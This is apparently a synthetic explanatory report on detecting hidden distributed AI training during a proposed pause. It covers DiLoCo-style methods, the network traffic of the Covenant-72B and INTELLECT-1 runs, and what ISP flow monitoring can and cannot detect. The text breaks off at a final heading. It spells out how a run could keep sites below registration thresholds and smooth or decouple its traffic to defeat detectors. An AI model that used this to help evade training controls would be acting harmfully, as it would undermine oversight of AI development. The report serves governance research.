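# Detecting wide-area distributed AI training through network traffic, payments and public coordination

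## Why a pause on AI training would have to look for distributed runs

Distributed training is the training of one AI model on computers at several separate sites that exchange updates over a network. Developers still train nearly all leading models in large data centres, where fast cables join thousands of specialised chips, and most proposals to pause or cap AI training rely on that concentration. A large data centre uses so much power and covers so much ground that an inspector can find it and then check what its chips are doing. A run spread over many small sites on the ordinary internet has no such building, so the authorities would have to find some other trace, such as the data passing between the sites, the payments for the chips, a public call for participants or the finished model.

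Smaller sites are harder to find, but how much harder is a matter of judgement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give rough estimates in H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip). They think a site above 100,000 units is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate one of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 units and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

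### Two designs for a pause

The lighter design comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *d/acc* (2025) he wrote that if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years, to buy time at a critical moment. One way to do this is to register hardware and verify its location. Another is to build a lock into new industrial AI hardware, so that the hardware would run only if it received three signatures a week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the signatories could not shut down one company's chips while leaving an army's running.

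Buterin left out consumer hardware because he did not want kill switches in people's laptops, and he settled for less than a total cut. The research group Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), put the world's stock of AI chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. A 99% cut would still leave about 157,000, roughly half of what the largest single data centre held at the time. Scattered over many owners, that capacity poses little danger unless somebody can combine it to train one model. Buterin called the scheme a stopgap, reasoning that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now.

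The stricter design is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the total arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. These limits are low by industry standards, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train.

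A second rule would require any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues chose this limit to support the first rule. At a realistic but optimistic rate, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and need two years to reach 10^24. An unregistered cluster could therefore train small models, but would train a forbidden one very slowly. This calculation assumes that the cluster works alone. If several clusters can share the work on one model, the training time falls with each one added.

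The agreement's definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are, and another clause forbids governments to break clusters up to escape registration. A distributed run on small sites would therefore violate the agreement, but enforcement would be difficult. MIRI conceded in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that an inspector who found one small cluster might be unable to disprove its owner's claim that it wasn't part of anything larger. The definition also covers chips joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, a speed that almost no connection outside a data centre reaches. MIRI chose that figure when most developers thought ordinary internet connections were far too slow for training. It has since added a limit on the memory of unregistered clusters.

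Lawmakers in the United States have also begun to propose pauses, with less technical detail. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and that developers would then have to submit their plans to the department in advance. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems by what they can do and proposes up to 20 years in prison for anyone who tries to circumvent the ban. The summary contains no compute threshold and no rule on small networked clusters, though the full bill may contain either. A ban based on capabilities would also cover distributed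 runs, but the department would first have to know that they existed.

An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the Senate in March, would halt the construction of new data centres. It would not stop a training run on chips already in offices, small server rooms and rented racks, because such a run needs no construction.

### How separate computers train one model

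A language model consists of numbers called parameters, often tens or hundreds of billions of them, which training adjusts. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next word, and calculates the small change to each parameter that would reduce the error. This list of changes, called the gradient, is as long as the list of parameters. The software applies the changes and repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times.

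To speed up training, developers put copies of the model on many chips and give each copy a different share of the batch. After every step the chips average their gradients, so all the copies stay identical. This exchange takes moments inside a data centre, but Epoch AI calculated that over a home connection with a typical upload speed, it would take about eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The whole training run would take some 5,000 years.

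The way round this is to exchange updates less often. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site, or node, takes its own copy of the model and trains it alone for a number of steps, the inner steps. Then the nodes synchronise, and a new round begins. What a node sends at the end of a round is the total change in its copy, known as the pseudo-gradient. If θ stands for the parameters that all nodes shared at the start of the round, and θᵣ for the parameters that node r has reached by the end, the pseudo-gradient is

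Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

and the next shared model is

θ(next) = θ − α × (average of all Δᵣ)

where α sets how far to move. With α equal to 1, the new shared model is simply the average of the nodes' separate models. DiLoCo's developers found that nodes could take up to 500 inner steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

Compression reduces the traffic further. Most entries in a pseudo-gradient are small, so a node can send only the largest (sparsification). It can also round the values it sends to a few bits each (quantisation). The node stores what it left out and adds that to later updates, so the information is delayed rather than lost. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way over the internet. The nodes took 30 inner steps per round, then sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, each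 rounded to two bits, which made each message more than 146 times smaller than an uncompressed one. Together, the rarer exchanges and smaller messages reduce traffic roughly 4,400-fold compared with sending a full gradient after every step.

Training on separate nodes is less efficient because the copies of the model drift apart. Two nodes may each find a good solution while the average of the two is worse than either, much as the midpoint between two valleys can lie on a hill. Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that a run on eight nodes needs 1.5 times as much computing as a run on one node to reach the same result. Naively extending that trend to 10,000 nodes gives a sixfold increase. Epoch AI considers this serious but manageable, since an operator can train for longer or add machines.

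Memory is another limit, because in the basic method every node must hold the whole model, so small nodes can only train a small model. Some developers instead split the model and give each node a few of its layers. The nodes must then pass intermediate results to one another throughout the computation, but Pluralis Research has compressed those results up to 100-fold and trained a model of 8 billion parameters this way. Later stages of training are easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting problems and receiving scores, much of the work is generating the attempts, which nodes can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes on this kind of work for INTELLECT-2.

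### Open runs and closed runs

An open run recruits its participants in public. Covenant-72B took this furthest by being permissionless, meaning that anyone with suitable machines could join without the organisers' approval. A public blockchain coordinated the participants, or peers. Lidin and colleagues contrast it with two earlier public projects, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience, which accepted only approved contributors. Runs like these are easy to find because the organisers need other people's chips and so announce them publicly. A government would struggle to stop one whose participants live in many countries.

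A closed run uses only sites that its operator controls or trusts. Some are easy to see: Microsoft, Google and other large companies are linking gigawatt-scale data centres to train one model across several of them, and those buildings are too large to miss. The concern for a pause is a closed run that someone hides by using small sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), MIRI researcher Robi Rahman considers a well-funded developer who keeps every site below the registration threshold and never reports the model. Rahman argues that heat and electricity use would no longer reveal the sites, so the authorities would have to rely on monitoring networks and on people who visit or work at the sites.

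The evidence on closed runs is mostly indirect. Open runs publish their methods and results, and a hidden operator could use the same methods, probably more easily, because they would not have to guard against strangers who submit faulty or dishonest updates. Estimating how far the methods would work beyond the scale of the open runs requires simulation.

### How large the runs have become

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computing used by distributed projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while computing at the frontier had grown roughly fivefold a year. If both trends held, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

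Epoch AI does not expect the trends to hold that long. It thinks organisers will struggle to gather enough chips, but that bandwidth will not be the obstacle. Its first comparison is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, which at its peak had enough computing power for a run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Its second is Bitcoin's network, which suggests a higher ceiling because the roughly $30 billion spent on its equipment could instead buy enough AI hardware for a run of 3×10^27 FLOP. From these, Epoch AI concluded that distributed networks might grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but would probably not reach the frontier this decade.

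For a pause, however, the legal limit matters more than the frontier, and distributed runs are already close to that limit. A common rule of thumb estimates a run's total FLOP as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, comes to 6×10^22 FLOP, six times the level at which the MIRI agreement would require approval. Covenant-72B comes to about 4.8×10^23, nearly half the level at which the agreement would ban a run outright. It was the largest open run when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026, and Rahman still listed it in May as the largest published run of the DiLoCo type. At 20-fold growth a year, the largest runs would double in size, and so reach the ban level, in about three months.

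A pause would also make it easier for distributed networks to catch up with the leading laboratories. If the laboratories stopped training and the networks kept growing at their previous rate, the networks would close a 1,000-fold gap in a little over two years. It would probably take longer, because a pause with any control over chips would slow the networks too, and would likely scare off some of their contributors.

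Models trained over the internet perform respectably but are some years behind the leading models. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size that Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6% after training in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it does suggest that the loss in quality at this scale is modest.

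### What it would cost to pass the limits without registering

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a hidden run would need. He set difficult conditions for the operator: sites no larger than 16 H100-equivalents, an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection, and a government actively searching. But he allowed the run to last up to two years. Today the practical limit is about four and a half months, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer run. If a pause slowed progress in chips and methods, starting later would gain less and long runs would become worthwhile.

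The simulator starts from the raw number of operations and makes two deductions. The first, η, covers what is lost by working apart:

C(local) = C(raw) × η

Here C(local) is the computing that would do the same work in a single cluster. Long gaps between synchronisations cost 2 to 10% in the runs he modelled, and compression about 1%. The drifting of the copies usually costs far more, and can leave as little as 15% of the computing effective. The second deduction, χ, reflects the shortage of memory:

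C(quality) = C(local) × χ

An operator limited to small sites has to train a model that is too small for the computing spent on it. Past a certain point, training a small model on more text improves it little, and a developer with one large cluster would have used the same computing to train a bigger model on less text. C(quality) is the amount of well-planned, centralised computing that would produce an equally good model.

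| Computing to be reached (FLOP) | Rule that applies from this level | Cost of hardware | Worth of the run after both deductions (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | $1.6 million | 1.3×10^24 |
| 10^25 | Safety evaluations under the EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 |
| 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports under California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 |

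The costs cover only hardware purchases, and they rise steeply. The first tenfold increase in computing multiplies the bill by about 19, and the second by more than 120. A small company could afford to break the strictest proposed limit. Only a state or a very large firm could pay for the last row, and it would get poor value for its money. A distributed run of 10^26 FLOP would yield a model no better than one from a centralised run of 2.1×10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Better methods would make such a model more capable today than GPT-4 was. But Rahman's statement that distributed runs could match current frontier models is hard to reconcile with his own figures, since the estimate he cites for GPT-5 is three times higher.

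The highest figures are also the least certain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated up to 300-fold in model size and 250-fold in the number of copies. The largest run in the table depends on splitting the model between sites, the technique with the least evidence behind it. Under more cautious assumptions about that technique, a run of this type can be worth about half as much. Rahman also assumes that the operator has enough good text to avoid repeating any, but the largest runs would need more than anyone has yet assembled from the open web.

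Some of the errors probably make distributed training look less capable than it is. Rahman revised his settings after Covenant-72B was trained with updates compressed about nine times more than in the simulator, with negligible loss. The deduction for small models is also harsh, at least where the mismatch is mild, because developers often choose a smaller model to make it cheaper to use. Of the three figures, the $1.6 million for the MIRI agreement's own limit needs the least extrapolation and is the most believable, which is awkward for the agreement.

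Distributed training is still unattractive under present conditions. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much over ordinary connections as in one place, and Epoch AI expects the leading companies to keep building data centres for that reason. A pause would remove the cheaper option, so a developer determined to continue would have to weigh the extra cost against not training at all.

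## What a distributed training run sends over the network

The nodes in a distributed run mostly send model updates. The size of these updates depends on a few settings that rarely change during a run, so anyone who knows the settings can calculate the volume of traffic fairly well. The timing of the transfers and the addresses involved depend on how the developers arranged the exchange, which varies widely among existing systems.

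### How much data a node sends and receives

In one synchronisation round a node sends

bytes per round = parameters × bits per parameter after compression ÷ 8

and its average sending rate, counting the time it spends computing, is

average rate = bits sent per round ÷ length of the round

Covenant-72B is a good worked example because its developers published the settings that the formula needs. The totals here are calculated from those settings, not measured. Without compression, each peer would have sent 32 bits for each of 72 billion parameters, or 288 GB a round. Each peer instead sent one value in every 64, using 14 bits: two for the value and 12 for its position in a block of 4,096. Lidin and colleagues calculated that an ideal code would need only about 7.4 bits for the position, but the codes that came close added too much overhead. Sending 14 bits for every 64 parameters works out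 to about 0.22 bits per parameter, or about 2 GB per update. The reduction from 288 GB matches the 146-fold compression that the developers report, so the calculation is probably right.

Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of data exchange. Uploads averaged about 12 Mb/s (megabits per second) over the whole round, or 135 GB a day. This is about a fifth of the typical home upload speed, which Epoch AI puts at 60 Mb/s.

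Downloads were much larger because each peer had to fetch the separate updates of all the peers chosen for that round, up to 20, and combine them itself. With 20 peers, this comes to about 40 GB a round, an average of 250 Mb/s, or 2.7 TB a day. On average only 16.9 peers were chosen, which lowers these figures by about 15%. The download grows with the number of contributors, so with 100 it would reach 200 GB a round, while each peer's upload would stay at 2 GB.

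The training text added little traffic by comparison. A peer processed about 12 million tokens a round, less than 50 MB at four bytes each, and fetched them in the background ahead of time. A peer that joined midway would also have needed a copy of the current model, about 144 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run trained a model one-seventh the size, but its updates were five times larger because it compressed them far less. Its nodes averaged their updates through an all-reduce, a standard procedure where nodes pass partial sums to one another until they all have the average. In the usual ring form, each node sends nearly twice the size of one update and receives the same amount, however many nodes there are. For INTELLECT-1 that would be about 19 GB each way per round.

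| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Inner steps per round | 100 | 30 |
| Bits sent per parameter | 8 | 0.22 |
| Size of one update (calculated) | 10 GB | 2 GB |
| Computing time per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Exchange time per round | 7 to 8 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Average upload (calculated) | 54 Mb/s | 12 Mb/s |
| Average download (calculated) | 54 Mb/s | 250 Mb/s |

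INTELLECT-1's exchange time is given as a range because Epoch AI gives 7 minutes, while Lidin and colleagues cite an average of 8.3 minutes when the run was at its largest, with about 14 nodes.

A larger model does not by itself raise the average upload rate. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a node with P parameters that processes D tokens a round at F operations per second needs 6 × P × D ÷ F seconds of computing. If it sends b bits per parameter, then, leaving aside the exchange time,

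average rate = P × b ÷ (6 × P × D ÷ F) = b × F ÷ (6 × D)

and P cancels out. A bigger model makes each update bigger, but the node takes proportionally longer to produce one. An earlier test of Covenant's training method bears this out roughly. It used a model of 8 billion parameters and slower chips, with rounds of under five minutes. Assuming the same compression, each node would have uploaded about 6 Mb/s on average, half of Covenant's rate for a model one-ninth the size.

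More computing power at a site raises its upload rate. Each Covenant peer had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, equal to roughly 18 H100s in raw speed. That is just above the 16-H100 limit for unregistered clusters in the MIRI agreement, so Covenant's uploads are a fair guide to what one small hidden site would send with the same settings.

Conventional training between sites exchanges data at every step, so it needs a much faster connection. In a lab test by the network equipment maker Juniper, *Training over 50km 800GE links with PTX routers* (2025), two clusters shared a training job over an 800 Gb/s link. The engineers expected traffic to average about 200 Gb/s, roughly 16,000 times Covenant's average upload.

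*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s. In a separate simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s, compared with 198 Gb/s for conventional training.

### How long the exchange takes

Covenant's reported 70-second exchange is too short for the bandwidth limits given with it. Lidin and colleagues report that time on the assumption that no node exceeded 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up. At those speeds, the 2 GB upload alone takes 143 seconds, and the 40 GB download takes ten and a half minutes. The earlier 8-billion-parameter test has the same problem if it used the same compression. Its reported exchange took 12 seconds under the same limits, but the upload alone would need 16 seconds.

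Several things could explain the difference. The limit may have applied to each of a peer's eight chips rather than to the whole peer, which would cut the upload to 18 seconds and the download to 79. That is much closer to 70 seconds, though still too long. Some of the transfer may have happened during the computing time, since peers could upload whenever they were ready and one with faster chips might finish its 30 steps early. The real connections may also have been faster than assumed. The published description of the limit is too brief to show which explanations are right.

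This greatly changes the traffic pattern but not the daily volume. To download 40 GB in 70 seconds, a peer needs about 4.5 Gb/s, so its connection would show a short, very high spike every 21 minutes and little traffic in between. At 500 Mb/s, the download would take up half of every round. A detector built for one pattern could easily miss the other.

INTELLECT-1's timing is less ambiguous. Sending 19 GB in 8.3 minutes takes about 300 Mb/s, which a good business connection can supply. Its nodes would have used the network heavily for eight minutes, then very little for the next 38.

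### Which addresses exchange the data

In a ring like the one above, each node sends to one neighbour and receives from another. A log of its connections would therefore show two heavy flows of similar size, which an investigator who found one node could trace to its neighbours. In other designs where nodes connect directly, each node contacts more of the others.

"Gossip" methods limit those contacts by having each node exchange data with only some of the others at a time. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a post by Koneputugodage for Pluralis Research, describes a version that splits the exchange in two. The nodes share their parameters in the background while they continue training, and stop only to share their gradients. This spreads the traffic over more of the round.

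Each of Covenant's peers uploaded its update to its own storage space at Cloudflare R2, a commercial file-storage service, and shared the location and credentials. A program called a validator scored the updates and chose the most useful ones, which every peer then downloaded from Cloudflare, so peers did not need to connect to each other. Lidin and colleagues preferred this arrangement partly because the validator could check updates before anyone used them, and partly because peers did not have to be online at the same time.

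A log of one peer's traffic would therefore show large transfers to and from Cloudflare but no sign of the other peers. Cloudflare, however, handled the entire exchange. An average of 24.4 peers were active at a time, including some whose updates the validator rejected. If each downloaded the average of 16.9 chosen updates, Cloudflare delivered about 800 GB a round, or 55 TB a day.

A central server produces a similar star-shaped pattern, except that the operator controls the center. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Google with this basic design. Each site, called a "learner", sends pieces of its model to a "syncer", which merges them and sends the result back. Learners contact each other directly only when one has been offline for a long time and needs a fresh copy of the model.

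An outside observer may not see the star, however. Google's syncer is divided into parts, one for each learner, which exchange data with each other. If an operator placed each part at the same site as its learner, the long-distance traffic would run between the parts, and the sites would appear to be connected directly. The syncer also needs only ordinary processors, so the site at the centre of the network may have no AI chips.

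#### Runs that split the model

In a pipeline, nodes form a chain and each holds a few layers of the model. Results pass forward along the chain and corrections pass back. The traffic depends on how much text passes through the chain, so the formula for updates does not apply.

For each token, a node passes on a list of numbers whose length equals the model's width. Covenant-72B has a width of 8,192, so at 16 bits per number a node would send 16 KB per token in each direction. If a chain of nodes trained a model of that width at the pace of a single Covenant peer, about 12 million tokens every 20 minutes, each link would carry about 1.3 Gb/s each way. The 100-fold compression that Pluralis Research has reported would reduce this to about 13 Mb/s, nearly the same as Covenant's average upload rate.

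The traffic, however, would continue for as long as the training does, without 20-minute gaps, because each node needs a constant supply of results from its neighbours. Epoch AI also points out that widening a model increases the computing with the square of the width, but the amount of data sent only in proportion to the width. Larger models therefore need less communication per unit of computing, which makes this design more practical for them.

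#### Reinforcement learning

In INTELLECT-2, the nodes that generated attempts at problems sent them as text to a smaller group of training nodes. They also had to download new versions of the model as training went on. The model had 32 billion parameters, so a full copy is 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, while an attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 KB. A node could upload more than a million such attempts before sending as much data as it received in one download.

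The resulting traffic resembles software distribution, with a large file going out to many machines and little coming back. The transfers don't need precise timing, because the nodes' copies of the model can be out of date, often by two to five steps according to Epoch AI. The generating nodes also did most of the run's computing, about four times as much as the training nodes. Only the much smaller training group would have had to exchange gradients, and those machines can be close together.

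### Why the regular bursts may disappear

Ordinary DiLoCo reduces total traffic but still sends the whole update at once at the end of each round. This is inefficient because the operator has to pay for a connection that can handle the burst but sits idle while the chips compute, and the chips sit idle during the burst. As a result, INTELLECT-1's chips were computing only 82% of the time, compared with 94.5% for Covenant.

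Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025 by Arthur Douillard and colleagues, deals with both problems. It divides the model into fragments and synchronises them at different times. If H is the number of steps between two synchronisations of the same fragment, the nodes exchange fragment p at every step t for which

t mod H = t(p)

where t(p) is that fragment's own place in the schedule. Each fragment travels as often as before, but the fragments no longer travel together. The nodes also continue training while the data is on its way, and apply the result a few steps later.

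Covenant's peers sent 2 GB every 21 minutes. If they had spread each update evenly over the 30 steps of a round, they would have sent about 66 MB every 40 seconds, with almost the same daily total. Epoch AI estimates that a well-planned schedule of this kind would have allowed INTELLECT-1 to be about twice as large over the same connections, so small projects have as much reason as Google to adopt it.

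*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), the paper behind the Pluralis post, reports tests of overlapping training and sending without dividing the model into fragments. Streaming DiLoCo's developers recommend an overlap of at most five steps, because later updates make the model worse. At the low connection speeds that interested the Pluralis team, five steps was too short to save noticeable time. Their 1.5-billion-parameter models also became unstable, and training failed after roughly 500 to 900 steps. They concluded that Streaming DiLoCo is probably stable because it sends the model in fragments.

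By the same measure, INTELLECT-1 would have gained little from overlap alone. Five of its steps took just under two minutes, while its exchange took seven or eight minutes. Five of Covenant's steps took more than three minutes, enough to cover its 70-second exchange. Strong compression therefore reduces the volume of data sent and also makes it easier to avoid the pause by overlapping the exchange with training.

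#### Evening out the flow

How smooth the traffic is depends on how the developers divide the model. Streaming DiLoCo divided it by layers, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues point out that a model with few layers then has too few fragments to send one at every step. They instead grouped the model's individual blocks of parameters into 24 fragments of similar size and sent one at every step. With their grouping method, the largest fragment is provably at most a third larger than it would be under the best possible grouping.

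Balancing the fragments smoothed the traffic and did not clearly reduce the model's quality. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, balanced fragments scored 54.4 on a set of text tasks and 37.6 on image tasks, compared with 55.3 and 35.5 for fragments cut by layers. The team therefore chose between the methods based only on how they affected the network.

The table that converts tokens into numbers was its own fragment, much larger than the rest, so each learner would still have sent one unusually large message every 24 steps. The team also tried a finer division that would have reduced the difference in size, but set it aside because it was complicated to implement.

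#### Removing the common pause

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all nodes to synchronize, so one slow site delays the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this requirement. Each learner trains continuously without waiting for the others, and the syncer merges the updates it has received once a minimum number of learners, usually just one, have sent theirs. A learner that stalls misses some merges and catches up later.

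Google did this because of hardware failures. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a chip failed about every half minute. Conventional training that can continue on fewer chips after a failure spent 58% of the available time on useful work, compared with 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners.

In an ordinary DiLoCo run, the sites start their exchanges at nearly the same moment each round, even when they have no direct connection. An observer loses this clue in a decoupled run, because each site follows its own pace. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also simulated a run that borrowed spare chips on a daily cycle, growing at times from four learners to 16. It finished in 62% of the original time with no loss of quality, and the number of sites taking part would have changed from hour to hour.

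But the model gets worse if the sites are completely independent. The researchers tested this with two types of chip, adding artificial differences in speed. When the syncer merged updates as soon as any one learner reported, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. It recovered to 37.0 when the syncer waited briefly for others to report, a delay called a grace window. Updates from different sites therefore still tend to arrive in groups, but every step or so rather than every 20 or 40 minutes. Each learner also sends the syncer a short progress report at every step.

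It is unclear how far a run could combine this steady flow with Covenant's very small updates. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues rounded the values in their updates to four bits, the model's prediction error rose by only 0.09%, but at two bits it rose by 32%. At four bits per parameter, a model of Covenant's size would produce 36 GB updates, about 18 times the size of Covenant's. Covenant did use two-bit values successfully, but its peers used later updates to correct for what they had left out of earlier ones, and they all worked from the same version of the model. The Google experiments do not show whether that correction would still work when sites have different versions.

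## Whether internet providers could recognise the traffic

Every node needs an internet connection, so some provider carries all of its traffic. The provider cannot read the content, because nearly all internet traffic is now encrypted. It would have to recognise training from how much data a line carries, when the data moves and where it goes. Network operators already log this information in flow records, which they use to manage congestion and trace attacks. Each record lists the two addresses that exchanged data, the number of bytes and the start and end times.

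### What flow records show

Routers on busy links cannot log every packet, so many take samples, for example by counting one packet in every 1,000 and multiplying the result by 1,000. This misses many small exchanges but measures large ones well. A 2 GB update from a Covenant-72B peer fills about 1.3 million packets of the usual 1,500 bytes. The router would count about 1,300 of them, which typically gives the update's size to within 3%. If the peer sent the update in 30 pieces of 66 MB, the router would count about 44 packets from each, and the typical error for a single piece would rise to 15%. The estimate for the whole day would be as accurate as before, so sampling obscures the timing of a run more than its volume.

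How much an observer can learn depends on its position in the network. The company that supplies a line sees all the traffic on it and knows the customer's name and street address. An internet exchange point, where many networks connect, sees only the traffic that crosses there. It often cannot tell one customer from another, because some providers put many homes behind a single public address. If a training run's 34 nodes used lines from ten companies, each company would carry three or four nodes on average. The companies would have to pool their records to discover that the nodes were working together.

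### How a node compares with other heavy users

OpenVault, a company that measures broadband use for US providers, reported in *Upstream Ascending* (2026) that the average upload in the second quarter of 2026 was 58.2 GB a month on cable lines and 94.1 GB on fibre. A Covenant peer sends 135 GB a day, so it would pass the monthly cable average in about ten hours.

| | Upload per month | Download per month | Download for each byte uploaded |
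|---|---|---|---|
| Average US cable customer | 58 GB | 653 GB | 11 bytes |
| INTELLECT-1 node (calculated) | 17.5 TB | 17.5 TB | 1 byte |
| Covenant-72B peer (calculated) | 4 TB | 81 TB | 20 bytes |

Only 0.23% of OpenVault's cable subscribers use more than 5 TB a month, uploads and downloads combined. Both kinds of training node would use far more than that, so a provider could pick out either kind on a home connection from its monthly usage totals, without any flow records.

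It would still be one of many, since 0.23% of a network of 100 million lines is 230,000. OpenVault found that this group had grown by 34% in a year, a rate at which it would double in under two and a half years. Average uploads grew by 19%, faster than in either of the two years before, and OpenVault attributes the rise to cloud storage, security cameras and AI tools. *Broadband Usage 1Q 2026* (2026), a post on the telecoms blog POTs and PANs, suggests that most households would probably be surprised by how much their computers upload. If a provider phoned the owner of a suspicious line, even an innocent owner might therefore be unable to give a useful answer.

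Some ordinary uses come close to Covenant's upload. Six security cameras that each stream 2 Mb/s to the cloud send about as much. So does a video editor who uploads three hours of footage a day at 100 Mb/s. The first full backup of an office server can run to several terabytes, but it ends after days or weeks, while a training run may last for months. INTELLECT-1's traffic looks more like file sharing, in which a computer exchanges large amounts of data in both directions with many distant addresses at all hours.

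A provider searching for unusually heavy uploading would have to measure absolute volumes, because comparing uploads with downloads would miss some training nodes. Most homes mainly watch video, so they download more than they upload. A test for lines that upload a lot relative to what they download would catch INTELLECT-1's nodes but miss Covenant's, which downloaded 20 bytes for every byte they sent. That ratio of downloads to uploads is higher than the average household's.

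The comparison with households also makes the search look easier than it would be. Sixteen H100 chips draw far more power than a home normally uses, so a hidden node would more likely be in an office, a workshop or a rented rack. OpenVault's averages include small businesses as well as homes, as POTs and PANs points out, but the report does not give separate figures. Several terabytes a day may be normal for a film studio, a hospital that sends scans to the cloud or a company that hosts websites.

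### Looking for a rhythm

Timing could help distinguish training from other heavy use. A detector can calculate how strongly the number of bytes a line sends each minute correlates with the number it sends k minutes later, for many values of k. A line that sends a burst every 21 minutes gives high correlations at k = 21, 42, 63 and so on. A day contains about 68 of Covenant's rounds and 31 of INTELLECT-1's, which is plenty to detect a regular pattern.

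Backup programs, cameras and databases also work on timers, so a regular rhythm alone is weak evidence of training. A run that spread out its updates as Streaming DiLoCo does would not show this rhythm, because its minute-by-minute traffic totals would be nearly flat.

A more specific sign is that distant lines send bursts of traffic at the same moments, round after round. Checking every pair among 100 million lines would take about 5×10^15 comparisons. Even if unrelated lines matched by chance only once in a billion comparisons, the detector would report five million innocent pairs. Checking only the 230,000 heaviest users would take about 26 billion comparisons and produce about 26 chance matches, which investigators could check by hand.

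The true number would be higher, because traffic on innocent lines is not independent. Thousands of offices start their backups on the hour, and a software company's new release sets off downloads everywhere at once. A provider would need to identify these common causes and subtract their effects. The provider would also lose much of the signal from a run like Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, which has no common pause.

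### Learning the pattern of encrypted traffic

Engineers can train a classifier, a program that learns to label traffic from examples, instead of writing rules by hand. When traffic is encrypted, the classifier can still use the sizes of the packets, their direction and the gaps between them. Engineers can record as many examples of common applications as they want, but for distributed training they would have to rely mainly on the open runs, which differ from one another. INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged data among themselves, while Covenant's used a commercial storage service. A classifier trained on INTELLECT-1's traffic might not recognise Covenant's, and a closed run could resemble neither.

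Cryptocurrency mining is better documented, because universities have spent years trying to keep it off their networks. In mining, computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle and earn coins when they succeed. In *Detection and Practice of Cryptomining Behavior Based on Deep Packet Inspection*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues describe a system at the edge of a university network. It searched the content of packets for the sequence of messages that mining software exchanges with its server, and checked addresses against a regularly updated list. They report that it found infected machines in real time and blocked their connections.

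This approach depends on readable packets and current lists. *A Two-Stage Encrypted Cryptomining Traffic Detection Mechanism in Campus Network* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2024) notes that most mining services now support encryption, which usually prevents inspection of the content. Some services also change their names and addresses often. As the lists go out of date, the detector misses miners and flags innocent users. A classifier for training traffic would also go out of date each time developers changed how nodes exchange updates, which they have done repeatedly in the past three years.

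Rahman's rating of training-traffic monitoring is based on reasoning about the traffic's volume and routing, without a trial, and Rahman says more research is needed to find out whether any method would work. Laboratory accuracy would be a poor guide to performance on a national network, because a typical test set contains similar amounts of target traffic and other traffic, while the training nodes would be a few internet lines among many millions.

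### Why a good detector would still be mostly wrong

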